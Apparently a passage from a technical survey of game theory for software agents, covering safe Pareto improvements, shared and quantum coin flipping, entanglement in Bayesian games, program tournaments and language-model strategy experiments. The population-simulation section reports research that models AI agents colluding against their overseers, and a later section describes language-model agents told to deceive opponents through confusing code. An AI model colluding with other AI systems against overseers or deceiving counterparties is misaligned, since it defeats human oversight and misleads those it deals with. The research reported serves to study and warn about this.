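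Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments, including to outsiders. In their version of Chicken, the drivers get 3 each if both swerve, 5 and 1 if only one does, and −9 each if they crash. The drivers first write down their choices. If both write "dare", they actually swerve and each pays 12 to an outsider, so each still ends up with 3 − 12 = −9. Daring is as risky as before, so the drivers have no reason to choose differently, but nobody crashes.

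The drivers profit by selling the right to these payments in advance. In the equilibrium where each dares with probability 1/6, both dare in one game out of 36 on average, so the right to receive 24 when that happens is worth 24/36 = 2/3, which they share. The buyer must have no influence over the game, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have played, because it would reveal what the buyer expects. The drivers must also not push the price up by committing, before the sale, to dare.

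*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also covers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to act on it. In that case, a safe improvement exists whenever the default game could still end inefficiently after the players rule out options that are always worse than another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game others will play.

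Players usually have many safe improvements to choose from, and they may prefer different ones. In the first territorial dispute, A could propose replacing the war with an 80/20 lottery and B could propose a 40/60 one, and neither lottery would leave anyone worse off than fighting. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, payments made safe improvements more common but also tended to make it harder to bargain over which one to choose.

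### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use visible code to solve part of this problem. In their example, two AI assistants each choose one of three slots for a meeting between their owners. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet and both get nothing.

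If each assistant expects the other to give in, the first insists on slot 1, the second insists on slot 2, and nobody meets. A renegotiation program keeps its stubborn default but adds a second stage:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up a replacement for that outcome that is at least as good for both players.
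4. If the other program has the same replacement, play it. Otherwise, play the default.

If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. Adding this renegotiation stage never hurts a player, as long as the other program doesn't punish that player for being willing to renegotiate. But both programs have to name exactly the same replacement, so the players could disagree about that too.

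In a more flexible version, each program specifies a set of acceptable replacements, which may depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the defaults stand. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can get the same results under a different rule by adjusting its set.

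DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player then does at least as well by being willing to accept a certain minimum, which is the lowest payoff that it gets in any efficient outcome. In the game of chicken where a crash costs each driver 100, the efficient outcomes range from −1 for A and 5 for B to the reverse, with lotteries in between. Each driver's minimum is therefore −1. The argument goes as follows:

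1. Suppose A's program would otherwise end in a crash. A adds to its set all the outcomes that give B exactly −1 and A at least −1.
2. If B's program accepts none of them, nothing changes.
3. If it accepts one, A is better off than in a crash. A also gives up no chance of a better deal, because the new outcomes give B nothing above its minimum to hold out for.
4. B can reason the same way. Both sets then include −1 for each driver, so they overlap, and neither driver gets less than −1.

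The conclusion only requires each player to choose the best program given its own beliefs, which may be badly wrong but must meet two conditions. Each player must be certain that a program that never renegotiates will treat a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default. It must also be certain that if it adds the outcomes in step 1, the other program won't withdraw anything from its own set in response. An opponent committed to punishing any sign of flexibility, as one might be in a commitment race, would violate these conditions.

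The model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and choose the program that accepts more outcomes when two seem equally good. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that conditional disclosure might extend the result to players with secrets, but leave this for future work.

### Why nothing more is guaranteed

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in games where the players can't all get their best outcome at once, renegotiating repeatedly doesn't guarantee them more than a tiny amount above the minimum. This holds however many rounds there are, even if each round improves the outcome.

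In Chicken, suppose each driver believes that the other will resist at first but eventually accept nearly the worst efficient deal. A then expects to finish with almost 5 by conceding just enough to leave B slightly above −1. Conceding more would gain A nothing, and conceding less would probably lose the deal. B reasons the same way and concedes just as little. The outcome improves in every round, but both drivers finish only slightly above −1. A coin toss would have given them 2 each. The drivers' beliefs are mistaken, but they satisfy all the theorem's conditions.

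The minimum helps a lot in this game, where it replaces −100 with −1, but it doesn't help in the flour deal. Every division of the $10 is efficient, including those that give either firm nothing, so each firm's minimum is $0, the same as it gets when both demand $6. In the territorial dispute, each side's minimum is also 0, which is less than the 40 and 20 they expect from war.

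## Shared coins and entangled particles

Many of the agreements described so far depend on a lottery. Drawing lots can replace a war, one coin toss would give the trend setter and the copier 5 each, and programs that simulate each other can enforce more deals with shared randomness than with private randomness. All need a random result that both sides see and neither controls.

A shared coin is especially useful when nobody can divide the prize. Suppose the flour supplier has one early delivery slot, which is worth $4 to either the bakery or the café. If only one firm claims the slot, that firm gets it. If both do, the supplier gives it to another customer. If each firm independently claims the slot with probability p, each wins it with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so each averages at most $1. If they toss one coin to decide who claims the slot, each averages $2. The loser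 of the toss gains nothing by claiming the slot anyway, so nobody has to enforce the result. A lottery for a territory is harder to sustain, because the loser may prefer to fight.

### Instructions that only one side sees

The coin toss is a simple correlated equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In other correlated equilibria, each player sees only part of the random result. Take a game of chicken with these payoffs, A's first:

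| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A dealer shuffles three cards, each with an instruction for driver A and one for driver B. Both drivers are to swerve on the first card, only A on the second, and only B on the third. The dealer draws a card and tells each driver only their own instruction.

If A is told to go straight, A knows that B has been told to swerve, so obeying earns 7 and swerving earns 6. If A is told to swerve, B is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The same holds for B, so neither driver gains by disobeying. Each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, compared with 4.5 if they tossed a public coin to decide who swerves, and about 4.67 in the equilibrium with independent dice, where each goes straight a third of the time.

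The gain depends on each driver seeing only its own instruction, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight and get 7. So this scheme doesn't work for an agent whose memory the other side can read during the game. Such an agent may not need it, though, because two programs that read each other's code can enforce 6 each.

### Making a coin without a dealer

Two agents who distrust each other may have no dealer they both trust. They could instead use a public source of random numbers or generate a coin flip together. In a jointly controlled lottery, each agent submits a bit, 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

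Suppose the bakery picks its bit with equal odds and the café submits 1 with some probability q. As long as the two choices are independent, the bits match with probability

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. One honest side is therefore enough to make the coin fair, and a firm with good dice doesn't have to trust the other firm's. But the dice must be unpredictable. If the café can compute the bakery's bit from a visible seed, it can choose whichever bit makes it win.

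In Kalai and colleagues' commitment games, the players attach numbers between 0 and 1 to their commitments, and these combine in much the same way. The result is the fractional part of their sum. If the trend setter submits 0.62 and the copier 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43. Suppose they have agreed that the trend setter gives up if the result is below 0.5 and the copier gives up otherwise. The copier then gets 10 and the trend setter gets nothing. Over all possible numbers, each player gets 5 on average. A player can't change these averages by choosing a particular number, provided that the other picks one at random.

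This works because both players submit their commitments at the same time. A copier that had already read 0.62 could submit 0.5, for a result of 0.12, and collect the 10 every time.

The same problem arises over the telephone, where somebody has to speak first. Manuel Blum posed the problem of flipping a coin by telephone in 1981, as Mochon (2007), in *Quantum weak coin flipping with arbitrarily small bias*, recounts. The solution is for the first speaker to commit to a bit without revealing it. A modern version uses a hash, or short fingerprint:

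1. The bakery draws a random bit and a long random string, and sends the café a hash of the two together.
2. The café sends its own bit.
3. The bakery reveals its bit and the string. The café recomputes the hash to check them, and the sum of the two bits decides.

The café can't work out the bakery's bit from the hash. If the bakery had hashed the bit without the string, the café could hash 0 and 1 and see which matched. The bakery can't change its bit after step 2, because it would need to find another string that gives the same hash with the opposite bit.

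The bakery could still refuse to go on once it sees that it has lost. Under Mochon's rule, the honest player then declares victory. This is enough if the two sides want opposite results, because refusing is then no better than losing.

The method fails if the café can read the bakery's memory between steps 1 and 3, but the bakery can share its code without exposing its memory. The café can inspect the program beforehand, and the bakery can then draw its bit from quantum dice and keep it hidden until step 3.

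It also fails against an opponent with enough computing power to break the hash. Aharonov, Chailloux and colleagues (2014), in *A simpler proof of existence of quantum weak coin flipping*, credit Richard Cleve with proving in 1986 that if players exchange only ordinary messages, with no limit on computing power, one of them can always force the result it wants. Arora, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, derive this result from von Neumann's minimax theorem. An exchange of messages that ends in a win for one side is like a finite board game without draws, so one player must have a winning strategy, which it can find if its computing power is unlimited.

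Distance can replace the computational assumption. Suppose each firm has representatives at two sites 300 km apart. At an agreed moment, the bakery hands over its bit at one site and the café does the same at the other. Light takes a millisecond to get from one site to the other, so if both bits arrive within that time, neither can depend on the other. According to *An Entanglement-Based Protocol For Strong Coin Tossing With Bias 1/4*, two separated sites make perfectly secure coin tossing possible.

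Buying a list of shared coin flips in advance is less safe. Mochon points out that both sides could look up the results early, and a cheat could then arrange the order of events to win the important tosses. The bakery, for instance, could delay negotiating its largest order until the next flip on the list was in its favour.

### Quantum coin flipping

Quantum communication can protect a coin toss against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice and Bob take turns operating on a few particles and sending some to each other, then each measures the particles they hold. Both know the whole protocol from the start, so neither gains anything by reading the other's program. Mochon's proof assumes that a cheater can't tamper with the other party's laboratory.

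How fair the coin can be depends on what the two sides want. Strong coin flipping has to stop each side from pushing the result in either direction, and the physicist Alexei Kitaev proved a limit on how well any quantum protocol can do this. The probability that Alice can force a given result, multiplied by the probability that Bob can force that same result, is at least 1/2 (Chailloux and Kerenidis, *Optimal quantum strong coin flipping*, 2009). At least one of them can therefore force it with a probability of at least 1/√2, or about 70.7%. *Toward a general theory of quantum games*, by Gutoski and Watrous, gives a proof that shows why this limit holds. If Bob cannot force a result on Alice, she can push the coin towards that result herself. Chailloux and Kerenidis showed that protocols can get as close to the 70.7% limit as one likes.

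Two bargainers who both want the larger share need only weak coin flipping, which protects each side only against the other winning too often. Bob may be able to force "Alice wins" every time by losing on purpose, but Alice has no reason to prevent this. Kitaev's product can therefore equal 1/2 even if Alice can force her own win only half the time.

Mochon proved that quantum protocols can come as close to this ideal as one likes. In one family of protocols, a cheat's chance of winning approaches

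(k + 1)/(2k + 1),

which is 2/3 for k = 1, 3/5 for k = 2 and about 52% for k = 10. The proof relies on a kind of puzzle that Kitaev invented. Two points of weight 1/2 start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a plane, and certain rules govern how one may split, merge and move points along horizontal and vertical lines. Any legal sequence that ends in a single point corresponds to a coin-flipping protocol, and the coordinates of that point limit how often each side can win by cheating. Mochon found sequences that end arbitrarily close to (½, ½).

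Kerenidis and Zhang (2011) applied Mochon's coin to game theory in *A quantum protocol for sampling correlated equilibria unconditionally and without a mediator*. As Aharonov and colleagues describe it, the coin lets two players reach correlated equilibria without a dealer or computational assumptions.

Nearly fair quantum coin flips require a very large number of messages. The bias ε is the amount by which a cheat's chance of winning can exceed 1/2. Miller (2019), in *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, proved that the number of messages must grow at least exponentially in 1/√ε. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) dates the first explicit protocol with arbitrarily small bias to 2019. Experiments are at an early stage, and the same paper dates a laboratory demonstration of weak coin flipping over a few kilometres of optical fibre to 2023.

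Penalties for cheating make the task easier. In Arora and colleagues' version, the winner gets 1 point and a player caught cheating loses a set amount. If that penalty is also 1 point, a protocol with 24 qubits (two-state quantum systems) and 25,180 messages limits a cheater's average score to 0.59 points, compared with 0.5 for honest play. If the coin decides which firm gets $6 and which gets $4, the cheater gains up to 18 cents on average. With a penalty of only 0.01 points, another protocol cuts the advantage to a hundred-millionth of a point, but it takes 10¹⁶ messages, or about 300 years at a million messages per second. The hash method takes three messages, so a quantum coin makes sense only for an agent that expects its opponent to break the hash.

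### The CHSH game

Entangled particles can also do something that no coin can, and the standard demonstration is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Alice and Bob are on the same team and can't communicate. A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and a random bit y to Bob, and they answer with bits a and b. They win by giving different answers if x and y are both 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

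Without entangled particles, Alice and Bob win at most 75% of the time. Suppose Alice plans to answer a₀ to 0 and a₁ to 1, and Bob plans to answer b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the fourth. Any fixed plan therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of bits. A shared coin doesn't help, because it only lets them choose among fixed plans.

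With a pair of entangled photons, Alice and Bob can win about 85.4% of the time. Alice measures her photon's polarisation at 0° if x = 0 and at 45° if x = 1. Bob measures his at 22.5° if y = 0 and at −22.5° if y = 1. Each answers with the result. The probability that the two results match is cos² of the angle between the measurements. That angle is 67.5° if both bits are 1 and 22.5° otherwise. The answers therefore match 85.4% of the time when they should match, and differ just as often when they should differ.

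However, entanglement can't carry messages. Alice's result is 0 or 1 with equal odds whichever angle Bob uses, so she learns nothing about his bit from her photon. Agents therefore can't use entangled particles to get around a ban on communication or to learn each other's secrets.

### Bargains with private information

The CHSH game has the same form as a game in which each player has private information, as Brunner and Linden (2012), in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory*, pointed out. In one of their examples, two companies are thinking of buying land together. Company A knows whether extracting a resource from it would be cheap or expensive, and company B knows whether the market supply of that resource is low or high. Both possibilities are equally likely in each case. The companies decide separately whether to bid, and each receives the payoff in this table:

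| | Neither bids | One bids | Both bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low cost, low supply** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **One low, one high** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **High cost, high supply** | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With ordinary advice, such as a shared coin, each company averages at most 1.5. They can reach this if A bids whenever its cost is low and B never bids. With entangled particles, each averages about 1.5365.

Talking would help the companies much more. If they told each other what they knew, exactly one would bid in every case except the last, and each would average (4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2. Brunner and Linden assume that the companies don't want to reveal such figures. Agents with visible code could instead use programs that reveal a secret only to a program that won't exploit it, and would then have no use for the particles.

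These two companies always earn the same amount, so their interests don't conflict. *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games* (Pappa, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which the players' interests do conflict. Alice and Bob each have a secret random bit and two possible actions. If both bits are 1, they earn 3/4 each by choosing different actions. Otherwise, they have to choose the same action. One action then pays Alice 1 and Bob 1/2, and the other pays Alice 1/2 and Bob 1. Any other combination of actions pays nothing.

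The two players receive a total of 1.5 each time they succeed, and they succeed exactly when they would win the CHSH game. Their combined average is therefore at most 1.125 with ordinary advice and about 1.28 with entangled particles, or 0.5625 and 0.64 each if they split it equally. Neither player gains by departing from the quantum strategy. When Pappa and colleagues ran the game with a commercial source of entangled photons, the players averaged 0.621 and 0.625.

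A player might still refuse the particles, because the same game has an equilibrium without advice that gives one player a payoff of 0.6875 and the other 0.4375, and the favoured player would rather keep that. Rai and Paul (2017), in *Strong quantum solutions in conflicting-interest Bayesian games*, found games without this problem, where entangled particles give each player a higher payoff than that player's best equilibrium with ordinary advice. Banik, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Qubit Pure Entanglement as Optimal Social Welfare Resource in Bayesian Game*, proved that for any pure entangled state of two qubits, however weakly entangled, there is a game in which it is the best possible advice.

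Entangled particles are no better than ordinary shared randomness for players who have no private information. Each player would measure in one fixed way, and a dealer with ordinary cards can reproduce the results of any pair of fixed measurements. This applies to the flour deal, the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken, as long as everyone knows the payoffs.

### A quantum advantage without entanglement

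Until recently, every known example of helpful quantum advice in such games used entangled particles. In *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states*, Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026) found games in which unentangled particles are enough. The particles help by guiding one player without revealing what the other has chosen.

In their version of the CHSH game, the referee sends a bit only to Bob. Alice chooses x herself, along with her answer a. Bob gives his answer b and also guesses x. Both players earn 1 if the four bits satisfy the CHSH rule. They also have a bet on the guess. With one choice of stakes, Alice loses 1 and Bob gains 0.5 if he guesses correctly, while Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 0.5 if he doesn't.

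With ordinary advice, Alice and Bob can satisfy the CHSH rule more than 75% of the time only if Bob's instructions depend on x. But then Bob can guess x more than half the time, so Alice does better by ignoring the advice. At these stakes, no equilibrium with ordinary advice gives the two players an average payoff above 0.75.

With quantum advice, a source picks x and a at random, tells Alice both, and sends Bob a single photon. The photon's polarisation is 0° or 90° if x = 0, depending on a, and 45° or 135° if x = 1. Bob measures it at 22.5° or −22.5°, depending on y, and gets a winning answer 85.4% of the time. But he learns nothing about x, because no measurement can distinguish an even mix of photons at 0° and 90° from an even mix at 45° and 135°. His guess about x is therefore right half the time, neither player gains from the bet on average, and both players average 0.854.

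Wang and colleagues call what the players lose with ordinary advice a "price of privacy". In another of their games, which uses a puzzle on a three-by-three grid, quantum advice gives each player a payoff of 1, while ordinary advice can't raise their average payoff much above 8/9 if the stakes on the guess are high enough. Unentangled photons are much easier to produce and distribute than entangled ones, though Alice still has to trust the source not to reveal x to Bob. Wang and colleagues built these games to show the effect and hope the simplest ones will make it easier to find a natural application.

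### The quantum Prisoner's Dilemma

Physicists had earlier made a bolder claim, that quantum mechanics could resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999) describes a scheme in which a judge entangles two particles and gives one to each player. Each player performs an operation on their particle and returns it. The judge then reverses the entangling step and measures the particles to determine the payoffs. One allowed operation corresponds to cooperating and another to defecting, but there are also new ones, including one called Q. If both players choose Q, each gets 3, and neither gains by switching to another allowed operation.

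van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, replied in 2002 that the essence of this game fits into an ordinary table:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A plays Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Q has the same effect against either of the old moves as defecting and reversing the other player's choice. A judge could offer it as a third button, without any particles. The players could then earn 3 each, but they would be playing a different game, and the original dilemma would remain. Van Enk and Pike add that the correlations behind the CHSH game play no part here, because the particles are back in one place when the judge measures them.

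Eisert and colleagues expected part of this objection. They conceded that a judge could imitate the scheme with ordinary messages, but argued that the players would have to send four real numbers instead of two particles. That difference matters little in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where bandwidth isn't scarce. The result also depends on which operations the judge allows. Eisert and colleagues mention in a note that if players may do anything physically possible to their particles, other equilibria replace the one at Q. The equilibrium they would expect players to choose gives each player 2.25, the average of the four payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

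Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum games*, defend the scheme by arguing that mixed strategies also extend the original game, and that game theorists have long studied games in which an honest referee communicates with the players. This is a reasonable defence of quantum games as a subject, but the players still depend on a referee to offer them the extra moves. Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, sides with van Enk and Pike.

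Program games also change the Prisoner's Dilemma, by adding conditional programs as moves. But software agents can have readable code, whereas two rival firms are unlikely to find a judge who lets each reverse the other's decision. Brunner and Linden's land deal avoids the objection by leaving the game unchanged. The companies still only choose whether to bid, the payoffs stay the same, and the companies do better with entangled particles than they could with any ordinary advice.

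## Experiments with programs and language models

The theorems show that two programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can read each other's source code, but not whether programmers working separately would write such programs. In 2013, an online forum tested this by holding a tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code.

### Two tournaments

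Each entrant submitted a program written as one function in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once, and had ten seconds to read its opponent's code and return "cooperate" or "defect". A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. The organiser chose this rule so that no program would gain by freezing or making its opponent freeze.

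The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse arbitrary programs failed.

Luck had a large effect on the scores. Three entrants submitted identical programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader of the forum later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which moved the three random programs down to third, sixth and seventh place. The program with the best average, 37.1 points, cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that tried to run it twice would run out of time. The program with the second-best average had defected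 against every opponent in the original tournament.

Random play was therefore not the best strategy, but being able to read each other's code didn't lead the most successful programs to cooperate. This is compatible with the folk theorem, since mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. The rules also made the cooperative equilibria hard to reach. Entrants could discuss strategy but not copy each other's code, which ruled out CliqueBot's method. Many entries were very simple, and some of the elaborate ones were designed for elaborate opponents, which were rare.

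In a successor tournament in 2014, two programs played 100 rounds against each other instead of one. A program could call a built-in function that simulated its opponent, so it no longer had to analyse the opponent's code. The new tournament also eliminated low-scoring programs after each stage.

The organiser ran this tournament 1,000 times with 11 programs. In 963 of the runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated the opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and were written to defect if it wouldn't. A program that always defected never survived the first stage. In another 32 runs, a program called TatForTit won by defecting near the end of the final, while its opponent was still cooperating.

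Simulations don't have to loop forever in this game, because each program can simulate later rounds and no round follows the last one. One entrant described a simple design that uses this. The program punishes any past defection, and shortly before the end it simulates the remaining rounds and defects first if the simulation predicts that its opponent will defect.

But the 2014 result is weak evidence about the effect of visible code, because playing 100 rounds makes cooperation possible even when programs can't read each other's code. Tit for tat needs only the other player's last move. One of the two joint winners thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well as his own program.

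### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated how a population of their programs would evolve. They used outcomes they had already proved, so slow or faulty analysis was not a problem. In the simulation, programs meet at random to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program's share of the population grows when it scores above average. Biologists and economists call this model replicator dynamics.

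The main library contains eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot (which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate) and three programs from the 2013 tournament. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

When the programs can read each other fully, the equilibria fall into three groups. Everyone cooperates and earns 2 in the first group, and everyone defects and earns 0 in the second. In the third, each player picks at random among three programs, so both cooperate 11 times out of 18 and each earns 1.5 on average. Every simulated population ended up in the first group, though with a library of ten programs, 97.5% did.

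DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a share of at least 1/9. CooperateBot often survives beside it but couldn't survive alone, because DefectBot would exploit it. These results agree with the theorem that two DupocBots form a program equilibrium. Unlike the theorem, they also give a reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium instead of mutual defection.

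Programs that nearly always defected did best in the 2013 contest but die out in the simulation. The simulated programs have two advantages over the real ones. DupocBot always finds a proof if a short enough one exists, whereas a real search of that kind would take far longer than ten seconds. The simulated population can also adapt over many generations, while the 2013 entrants had one attempt.

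Duclaux and colleagues next repeated the simulations with partial transparency, where a program is given only the probability that it faces each possible opponent. These probabilities depend on how similarly the programs behave in one version, and on how similar their source code is in another. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how likely it must be that the opponent is one a program would cooperate with before it cooperates.

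Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In the behavioural version with a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code, while programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. In a few narrow ranges below the threshold, populations cycled without settling. Duclaux and colleagues present these results partly as a warning, because they use mutual cooperation as a model of AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

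The thresholds depend heavily on the choice of programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that cooperation collapses if both players can secretly change their programs, but the library of eight programs contains few that can pass for others. Adding a defector that is hard to tell from DupocBot could raise the threshold or remove it. The results also assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation when the code is fully visible, but partial visibility no longer produces a single threshold.

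### How well language models read strategies

A large language model can read a program without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well this works with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategy to find the correct answer.

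A model might recognise tit for tat by its name without following the code. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the program scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
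| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answering directly** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models lost only a few points when all the names in the program were scrambled, so they were mostly following its logic. This is an advantage over CliqueBot, which fails if the other program's code has a single extra space. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

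An accuracy of 88% is still low for agents that rely on reading each other. If two agents each misread the other 12% of the time, independently, both are right in only 77% of their meetings. The question was also easier than the one a negotiator faces, because it concerned a fixed, harmless opponent. A negotiator has to predict how a program will respond to the negotiator's own program.

The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that use chance. This fits the distinction between learning an agent's odds and learning the outcome of a particular random choice, but part of the difference may come from the test. A strategy that defects at random in 10% of rounds has a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting. If the correct answer comes from a single run, even someone who knows the odds exactly will be right about whether the strategy defects only 65% of the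 time.

### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write strategies as Python programs. Two agents, both based on Kimi-K2, each wrote a program that received the other's code as input, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw each other's program and the results, and wrote new programs. Each series consisted of ten such cycles, and the researchers ran ten series for each pairing.

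Each agent was given one of three instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were told to do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent, for instance through the way their code looked. In a program game the opponent sees the code that will run, so a deceptive agent can't show fake code and has to make its real code confusing.

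The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid where coins of both colours appear. A player gains one point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. The cooperative policy is to leave the other player's coins alone.

In general, all three types scored highest against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers fed the average scores into replicator dynamics, selfish agents took over every population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

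The language models may not have found a program equilibrium, even though the population cooperated. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten attempts, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and turned into variants of tit for tat. As in the 2014 tournament, the ten rounds of play could explain the cooperation without any reading of code. Having the same agents play a single round, with and without access to each other's programs, would show whether the cooperation depends on repeated play or on reading code.

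The agents themselves did keep using what they had read. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Reading therefore mattered mainly between games, when an agent decided what to write next. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that tried each of its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply, and picked the move with the best result.

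In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which two agents take turns rewriting their programs. On its turn, an agent reads the other's current program and has a language model, o4-mini, write the best program to play against it. The model then revises the new program several times, using error messages and scores from test games.

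They tried the method on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The hardest to solve by trial and error is probably the Climbing Game:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In one game, the best result is 11 each, which needs both players to choose 1, but a player who chooses 1 loses 30 if the other chooses 2. Agents that experiment blindly therefore tend to settle for something safer. Agents that could see each other's code reached the best result almost at once, and they did so just as easily in the other two games. The method was much less reliable in a foraging task, where two players on a grid have to pick up food together. Scores varied widely between attempts and got worse towards the end, so Lin and colleagues kept the programs from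 the 16th step, which had scored best.

These players had no conflict of interest, and the method would work differently if they did. The model reads the opponent's code before writing a program, but the program doesn't read it. The best reply to such a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect, so two agents using this method properly would end up defecting. In the flour deal, the first draft would decide the split. If the bakery's first program demands $7, the café's best reply is to demand $3, and the bakery then has no reason to change its program. To cooperate, the agents would need programs that respond to the other side's code when they run, as DupocBot does, and not just models that read the code and write the best reply.

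### Strategies in plain English

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, Glass replaced programs with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them evenly with the recipient or takes everything. A language model reads both players' documents and determines what the dictator's strategy implies for that recipient. Each of nine strategies played the dictator once against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

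Glass scored an amount v as ln(1 + v), so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Keeping all 60 is worth 4.11 and getting 30 is worth 3.43. Sharing therefore costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and the totals were as follows. The last column recalculates them from the same 81 decisions, with each unit worth the same:

| Strategy | When it shares | Glass's total | Total in plain units |
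|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 | 540 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient is cooperative but not too generous | 59.01 | 660 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 | 600 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient believes in reciprocity | 56.30 | 540 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 | 510 |
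| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 | 510 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 | 510 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 | 420 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 | 570 |

The top three are also the only strategies for which no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent. This is broadly what the theorems predict, since all three make sharing conditional on how the recipient behaves. Always sharing and never sharing both did badly.

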